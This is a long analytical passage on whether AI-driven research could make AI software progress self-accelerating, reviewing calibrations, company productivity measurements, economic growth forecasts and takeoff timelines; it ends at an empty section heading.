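Better software affects new ideas in two ways. The direct effect, from the idea production function, is a rise of 1−β per cent. The other effect runs through AI capability. Let v be the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, and u the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. (Research effort here combines people, AI systems and computing power for experiments.) The 1% improvement in software then raises capability by v%, research effort by u × v%, and new ideas by λ × u × v%. Growth accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

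(1−β) + λ × u × v > 1

Moving 1−β to the other side and dividing by β gives

r × u × v > 1

The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency.

Earlier conditions are special cases of this one. If AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, u × v is 1 and r has to exceed 1. If AI does a share s of the tasks and σ is 1, u × v equals s. The general version can be used without knowing why AI helps research as much or as little as it does, since a shortage of experiments, poor judgment and slow human review all lower u. But the condition describes only the present moment. Because u, v and r can all change, research could cross the threshold and later fall back below it.

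### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid if growth is steady. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also triples, which makes r equal to 1.

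They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training, gaining about 4.5 points with each doubling. They assume that doubling software efficiency raises the score by the same amount. If one point counts as one unit of logarithmic growth in capability, v is about 6.5.

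One more point therefore takes about 15% more efficient software, because 1/6.5 is 0.15. With r at 1, research effort has to grow at least as fast as software efficiency to keep growth from slowing. So each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%. (These are continuously compounded rates. As an ordinary percentage, the figure would be 17%.)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had by then found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been almost twelvefold.

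Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.56. This means each doubling of software efficiency leads to only a little more than half of another doubling, so the feedback helps but dies out.

### How solid are the three numbers?

The value of r depends heavily on which estimate of software progress one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the table shows what each implies if research effort triples every year.

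| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a later estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the reported 9% would already be enough. An r of 1.9, Chan and colleagues' highest central estimate, would also be just enough.

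The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, the same software progress implies a lower r. If AI has begun to speed up research, growth is no longer steady and this way of calculating r doesn't work.

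The least reliable number is u, the response of research effort. It rests on a March 2026 poll in which 130 people from Anthropic's research teams guessed how much more they produced than they would with no AI. The median answer was fourfold, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would put u at 2% to 4% a point. The calculation also combines data on two different models, since the Anthropic staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points come from another model.

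Research effort also includes computing, so it differs from output per person. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, quadrupling everyone's productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

All of these corrections lower the 9%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have been worth much more than the first. If the first 12 doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four was worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

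The capability response, v, is the best measured of the three, but it rests on the assumption that better software is interchangeable with more computing. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest software gains appear only at large scale casts doubt on that. If software did half as much for capability as the same increase in computing, each point would have to raise research effort by 31%. (The scale of the index itself doesn't matter. Stretching it to twice as many points would double v and halve the gain per point.)

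In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Their caution seems right, because varying r alone within a reasonable range can put the result on either side of the transition point, and nobody has directly measured how much one more index point speeds up research.

### When revenue buys more hardware

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of computing power. In practice, a better AI model earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth then accelerates if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1, even if each is below 1 on its own. The first is the software loop just described. In the second, revenue pays for more training computing and data, which raise capability even if nobody discovers better software. In the third, revenue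 pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which speed up software research.

If the software loop contributes 0.56, the other two have to supply 0.44. Spending on computing for training could supply all of that if each index point raised a company's budget by about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, which is about 7% per point on an index that rises 15 points a year.

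So a single company could be close to the line once money is included, even if its software loop is well below it. But the comparison is rough. Only some revenue growth comes from better models, and investors betting on future revenue fund much of the companies' spending. A bigger budget buys proportionally more chips only if chip prices stay the same, which is more plausible for one company than for a whole industry.

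### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related condition by asking what happens to one small extra improvement in AI. If it leads to a larger improvement in the next generation, which leads to a larger one still, the process amplifies itself. If each follow-up is smaller than the last, the effect dies away. He calls the ratio between them the recursive reproduction number, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

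reproduction number = share that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity. Hardening is how much the same improvement lowers the productivity of further research by using up ideas. The share that gets through, between 0 and 1, accounts for discoveries that fail in testing, wait for review or never make it into the next model. In the simplest self-improving case, where all discoveries get through and AI does all the research, the gain is λ and hardening is β, so the reproduction number equals r.

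Suppose an improvement could raise a company's research productivity by 15% but makes further ideas 10% harder to find. If the company realizes half of the potential gain, the reproduction number is 0.75. If it realizes 80%, the number is 1.2. The company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by reviewing and adopting discoveries more efficiently, without a more capable model.

Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that research has passed the transition point, a reproduction number of 1. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Just above 1, amplification is slow enough to look like ordinary progress. If a development cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.2, each cycle can multiply an extra gain by at most 1.2, so the gain takes at least 1.9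 years to double, however much research a company does.

The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 as the ideas available to current methods run out, and rise again after a breakthrough opens up new ones. Burtsev simulated this with a fixed limit on what current methods can achieve. Reaching 80% of that limit took 96 years without feedback, 74 years with feedback that never reached the threshold, 25 years when the reproduction number went slightly above 1 for a time, and five years with the strongest feedback he tried. He chose the parameters to illustrate different outcomes, not to forecast dates. But the second case shows that feedback can speed up progress substantially without ever sustaining itself.

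He also considers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose there are three, each with a reproduction number of 0.6. If one kept a discovery secret, the follow-up improvements would shrink and eventually stop, and the total gain would be 2.5 times the original. But if published papers, shared software and people changing jobs mean that each improvement also leads to one a quarter as large at each of the other two companies, the total follow-up is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. Because this is greater than 1, the field as a whole amplifies its own progress, even though no single company does. The general test uses the largest eigenvalue, as Davidson and colleagues did for software and chips.

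Measurements from one company could therefore miss a transition in the whole field. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of companies with 20% less research effort than the reference case covers the last stretch of progress in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that share little. These figures are also illustrative, and he has no estimate of how much AI companies learn from each other.

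### What the companies have measured

The best public evidence on u comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added new figures to the September ones. The table combines some of them with Anthropic's.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
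| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | About 4 times as high in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | From 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | From 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Hours worked by agents per hour worked by people in research | From below 1 before June 2026 to 3.1 in mid-August |
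| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | From 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | From $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by the November report |

Every row describes a level, either how much work people and machines do or how well machines do a given kind of task. A one-time gain in productivity speeds up progress only for a while, as a larger research staff does. Self-sustaining acceleration would require better AI, rather than more staff or chips, to make research effort grow at a rising rate.

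The levels are hard to interpret. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In the speed-up test, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain, Claude has a fixed goal and a score to check itself against. Agents do best under these conditions, even without deep ideas. OpenAI found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown a great deal. It warned that overall progress will probably be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

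The November figures show that automation is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If research needs both kinds of work, the amount people can do still limits the second kind.

Judgment matters even more for the third threshold, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these scores don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. The improvement within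 five months is more informative, though another copy of Claude graded the suggestions.

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, the company's evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because people would do only the few per cent of work that involves setting direction. The growth models support this only if the human share keeps shrinking or AI work can make up for a shortage of human direction. If AI work cannot make up for any of that shortage and the human share stays at 5%, for example, research effort could rise at most 20-fold.

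Anthropic gives one figure for a changing growth rate: the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is a real acceleration on METR's tests, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that it carries over to actual research. He compared such trends with the OpenAI data and found that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time are only about a thirty-third as long as an extrapolation from index scores would suggest. Between June and October, their length also grew far more slowly than the extrapolation. Researchers may have handed over messier work as agents improved, which would make the gap look bigger. Still, the feedback loop depends on how well AI does actual research, and the evidence of accelerating improvement is much weaker for that work than for METR's tests.

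### Is the growth rate rising?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to this question because it is roughly logarithmic, so exponential growth in computing and software produces a straight line. If the line gets steeper, the growth rate has risen.

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, which was above the pre-GPT-6 Astra trend for reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer). One score above a trend could be the start of a steeper line or a single jump, after which the slope stays the same. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, so under the calibration with r at 1, replacing the old record-holder with Fable 5.2 would have to more than double a company's research effort to meet the condition. Nobody has reported a gain that large from one model to the next.

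The most thorough attempt to find a change in slope is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

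This is evidence of a higher growth rate, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain it. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In Burtsev's model, such secrecy also lowers the reproduction number of the whole field. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. It had reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

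Training models to reason could also explain the steeper line, rather than AI that does research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing comment thread, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the overall trend did not double twice. Anthropic may have been later to train models to reason on a large scale. That would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together, and METR's view that AI was not the only cause at first.

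Part of the change may also have been a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they fit well with a jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope.

Even if AI caused the whole change, a constant productivity gain could explain it. Suppose training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency previously tripled each year. If AI then makes research effort four times as large, software progress becomes 2.3 times as fast with λ at 0.6 and four times as fast with λ at 1. The index would rise between 1.5 and 2.3 times as fast as before, which includes METR's estimate of 1.9. This speedup would not sustain itself, because if research effort stayed at four times its old trend, the index would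 gradually return to its old rate of increase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but so far there is evidence of only one increase, over about a year, at a company whose staff and computing power were also growing.

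## Would faster AI research mean faster economic growth?

METR found signs of faster progress in AI models, but GDP measures the value of all the goods and services an economy produces. Better AI raises GDP only if it can do work that customers pay for, and if firms adopt it and buy the equipment it needs. That work must also remain a large part of the economy after machines make it cheap.

Published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1–0.6% (the consultancy McKinsey) to 18% (a model by Korinek and Suh), according to Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

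### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capability, which helps AI systems find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Self-improvement needs only narrow capability, because better algorithms raise it and so lead to more new algorithms. Better algorithms may also raise broad capability, but the loop would continue even if they didn't.

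AI research could speed up without faster economic growth because algorithms are unusually easy to test. A developer can quickly see whether a program runs faster, and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Most paid work has no such clear measure of success, and the data an AI system would need to learn it may be scarce.

The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of software efficiency, A, multiplied by the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% rise in A. If that gain shrinks fast enough, growth in broad capability slows down while growth in software efficiency speeds up. In the running example with r = 1.5, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling of A also doubles broad capability, but the next brings only 0.8 doublings, the one after that 0.64, and so on. The growth rate of software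 efficiency then rises by 15% with each doubling of A, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by 8%. Software efficiency approaches a singularity, but broad capability never exceeds 32 times its starting level, or five doublings.

Cunningham and colleagues call this clean split a strong simplification. An acceleration might cover all tasks that are easy to check, including most coding and much of mathematics, and so affect the economy very unevenly. Gains could later spread to work that is harder to check.

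A purely narrow acceleration would be harder to sustain because it would bring in little extra revenue to spend on chips. The software loop would then have to sustain it alone, and one calibration puts the loop at only 0.56 of the required strength.

### Why cheap goods stop adding to growth

If AI does become good at paid work, the effect on GDP depends on σ, which here measures how easily people and firms can replace one kind of good or task with another. When σ is below 1, goods are complements, and the hardest ones to produce limit total output. Economists call these goods "weak links", the same term they use for human tasks that hold back research.

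For example, people spend 30% of their income on goods that AI can make and 70% on everything else. AI makes the first group almost free, while output of everything else stays the same. With σ at 0.5, total output as a multiple of its original level is

1 / (0.3/x + 0.7)

where x is how many times as much of the cheap goods the economy now produces.

| Output of the cheap goods | Total output | Share of spending on the cheap goods |
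|---|---|---|
| Original level | 1 | 30% |
| 2 times | 1.18 | 18% |
| 10 times | 1.37 | 4% |
| 100 times | 1.42 | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 1.43 | 0% |

Total output can never rise by more than 43%. People who get their software and films for almost nothing still want houses and nursing care, and that is where they spend the money they save. At first, 10% more of the cheap goods adds about 3% to total output. After a tenfold increase, another 10% adds only about 0.4%, because the cheap goods by then account for 4% of spending.

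Jones and Tonetti give the general limit. If machines become infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% | No limit |
| The example (30%) | +17% | +43% | +192% | No limit |
| All cognitive work (one-third) | +19% | +50% | +238% | No limit |

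Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. (Their draft reports 18% for cognitive work, but the formula gives 19%.) The economists behind Anthropic's scenarios, described below, use 0.5 and cite estimates above and below 1. So free software alone probably would not transform GDP, but the limit for all cognitive work is much less certain.

Computers are the best historical example. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Charles Jones (2025) said that the share of US GDP paid for computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s. It has since fallen to 2%, although computers are now everywhere, because their price fell faster than their use grew. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1. If computing could easily replace other things, its share of spending would have risen as it got cheaper.

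### The cautious case

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. But electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change the 2% trend in US income per person. Perhaps each new technology only kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find, and AI may do the same. Jones regards that as the pessimistic possibility and expects AI to change the economy profoundly over about 25 years. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the gains.

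He and Tonetti tried to measure this delay. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had kept improving their machines but never used them for additional tasks. Growth came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

They then simulated two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has across private business, where machines' productivity at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth stayed at 2%. In the second, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, with machines' productivity growing 9.5 points a year faster than people's. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The explosion follows just before 2060, but it never happens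 if some essential tasks always require people. In a later version, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the second case reaches 13%.

The second case already doesn't match actual growth. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so growth would have to jump before the economy could follow the simulated path.

The historical estimates also depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. Jones and Tonetti had it list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

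The slow start is a firmer result than the long-run outcome. In the first simulation, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or people always keep 3% of them. After that, the paths diverge. The long-run outcome depends on the total strength of the feedback from ideas, automation and investment. With a constant population, growth explodes only if it exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second. If population grows by 1% a year, even 0.95 eventually leads to growth of 19% a year, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly. In their approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the 0.95 to about 1.3, which is enough for growth to explode.

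In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They contrast this with the views of AI insiders such as Dario Amodei, who predicted 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who considered 30% or more possible.

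They advise people to think first about how much richer they expect to be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6% a year. An economy growing by 30% a year would be 51 times as large after 15 years. A slow start requires faster growth later. If growth stayed at 2% a year for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by about 6% a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

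According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes, rather than on work it does badly, on human contact or on scarce physical goods.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

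The last condition is stricter than the growth models require, because machines that build more machines can make output accelerate without it. Growth can also exceed 10% for a few years if firms quickly adopt a very useful technology.

Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. But they would win even if growth reached 14%, so the bet tests only the fastest forecasts, not their own baseline.

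GDP may also miss some of the benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than the extra output. If a new treatment gave people several more decades of healthy life, its price would be a poor measure of its value.

### The case for much faster growth

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows growth to explode. The simplest way is for robots to do physical work, including building more robots, so that labour no longer limits output. Higher output can also fund more research, which makes the robots better.

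In his San Francisco talk, Jones described how AI research might lead there. AI systems that can do most coding would design better algorithms and chips. Billions of virtual research assistants would then design better robots in simulation, and AI would control the robots well enough for them to do physical work. He thought each step could fail but saw no reason why any had to.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show that the US economy could reach double-digit growth by 2030 even without robots. Anthropic published their three scenarios without probabilities. The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

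| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
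| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The extreme scenario requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of human work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Under this scenario, that share grows more than 20-fold, to 30%, in three and a half years. By then, AI would be able to affect about 80% of work in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs.

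The 32% gain in GDP also requires a lot of investment. Higher productivity accounts for less than half of the gain, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would rise by 21%. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's rate of return, GDP would rise by 43%.

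In the model, faster research outside AI adds almost nothing to growth. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI speeds it up only by making the economy richer. A third more GDP pays for a third more research, but returns to research are low across the whole economy, so this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 and about 10% eventually. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

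Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios, says that the extreme one would probably require recursively self-improving AI. The model takes rapid gains in AI capability as given and calculates their effect on the economy, but does not include the self-improvement itself. So whether faster AI research would raise growth depends mainly on whether it makes AI useful for a wide range of work within a few years, and much less on whether it speeds up research in other fields.

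The 15% growth in this scenario is the rate for one year, and the average from mid-2026 is about 10%. The growth comes largely from more firms using AI for tasks it can already do or soon will. Without robots, AI can affect at most the 62% of human work that is cognitive, so this source of growth would run out once firms had adopted AI for all of that work, rather than leading to a singularity.

The economists who reviewed the draft disagreed about how realistic the scenarios were. Some saw the extreme one as a thought experiment, while others thought even the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

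### What the two sides disagree about

Charles Jones helped produce both the forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 and the scenario of 15% growth in 2030. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide between the two groups largely to economists' belief in weak links. But both of Jones's models include weak links, so weak links cannot explain the whole difference between the two growth figures.

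| | Physical work | Adoption and investment | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends continue | Automated at the historical pace | Gradual | To 2075 | 2.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computing | Automated at the computer industry's pace | Fast | To 2040 | Almost 10% (13% in the later version) |
| Moll and Imas | Much of it stays with people | Gradual | 10–15 years | 4–5% |
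| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Not automated | Very fast | To 2030 | 15% |

Jones and Tonetti's example of free cognitive work shows how much adoption and investment matter. Their formula gives a gain of only 19% because it holds the output of all other work fixed, so the people AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. If those people all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the formula would give 48%. If investment then continued until the return on capital was back to normal, GDP would be about 2.7 times its original level. AI has the same abilities and σ is 0.3 in all three cases.

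How fast the economy grows depends on how long those adjustments take. A 2.7-fold increase spread over five years adds about 22 percentage points to annual growth. Over 15 years it adds about 7 points, and over 30 years about 3.4. Two people could therefore agree on what AI will be able to do and how much richer it will eventually make everyone, but disagree about whether growth will reach double digits.

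Past experience supports the slower estimates. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them. AI may spread faster because much of it runs on equipment that firms already have. But Korinek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms used it for few of their tasks.

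The 2.7-fold limit applies only while people do the physical work. It would disappear if robots could do that work and build more robots. How soon robots can do this determines whether AI brings one large gain or continuing acceleration. Jones warns that it could take a long time, citing self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005. Jones and Tonetti add that people will probably still do tasks such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night for decades. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* forecasts much earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

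Some of the forecasts do not conflict because they cover different periods. Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100. Growth could average 4–5% until 2041 and still explode in the 2050s, once machines had taken over the last weak links.

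## How do forecasts of AI progress depend on the choice of regime?

Predicting when machines will take over the last weak links requires a forecast of AI progress. Forecasters make one by putting numbers into versions of the idea production function. They start with people doing most of the research, choose a rule for how the work passes to AI, and calculate when AI will reach certain milestones. The regime changes partway through the forecast, so the milestone dates depend on when the work passes to AI and how the equation behaves afterwards.

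### From Davidson's model to AI 2027

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early model of this kind. In it, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

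Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how much harder the last tasks are than the first. Suppose training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency triples, as in the earlier example. If doing every task takes 100 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them, AI goes from a fifth to all of them in less than two years without any speed-up from automation. If it takes 10,000 times as much, the same step takes three and a half years. Davidson gave about 65% odds that software progress would at some point accelerate on fixed hardware, but he expected this to last only until software had become 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. He also assumed that people would move to the remaining tasks without delay.

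In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month a scenario in which AI first takes over all the coding, then all the research, and then becomes far better at research than any person. In their takeoff forecast, they estimated how long people would need for each step on their own and divided that time by how much AI would be speeding up research at that point.

For example, they thought people would need about 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI that far surpasses them. They expected AI to speed up research 25-fold at the start of this step and 250-fold at the end. If the speed-up rises smoothly with progress, the step takes three and a half months. If it stays at 25-fold, as it might with machines of fixed ability, the step takes nine months. Most of the reduction from 19 years therefore comes from the speed-up assumed at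 the start, and the feedback loop shortens the step only by a further factor of two and a half.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was the single most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, however, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' medians were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the same takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

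### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since built a more detailed model. It treats coding separately from research taste, the judgment needed to choose good experiments. People and AI share the coding at first, and AI's share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. AI counts as an "automated coder" once a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People still matter at this stage because of their research taste. AI counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" once a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. From then on, the model is essentially in the self-improving regime.

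*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) showed that a calculation with three numbers gives results similar to the model's for the automated coder. It extrapolates AI's extra contribution to coding, which is the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra contribution doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra contribution would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one number at a time.

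| Assumption | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | May 2028 |
| An automated coder corresponds to a 32-fold speed-up | September 2028 |
| The extra contribution doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AI currently makes coding only 1.04 times as fast | About May 2030 |

The 3.5 months come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. So the present speed-up matters much more than the exact definition of the milestone, and it is also hard to measure. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's task lengths, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but in the full model all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute.

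The forecasts had already shifted to earlier dates in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update made the dates only slightly earlier. It also accounted for the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

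Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simpler model in 2026 with deliberately conservative assumptions. AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and research labour rises in line with the 1/(1−m) ceiling. His median date for automating 99% of AI research was late 2032. Although the model never leaves the mixed regime, research output rose at least 300-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations.

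### How one measurement moved the dates

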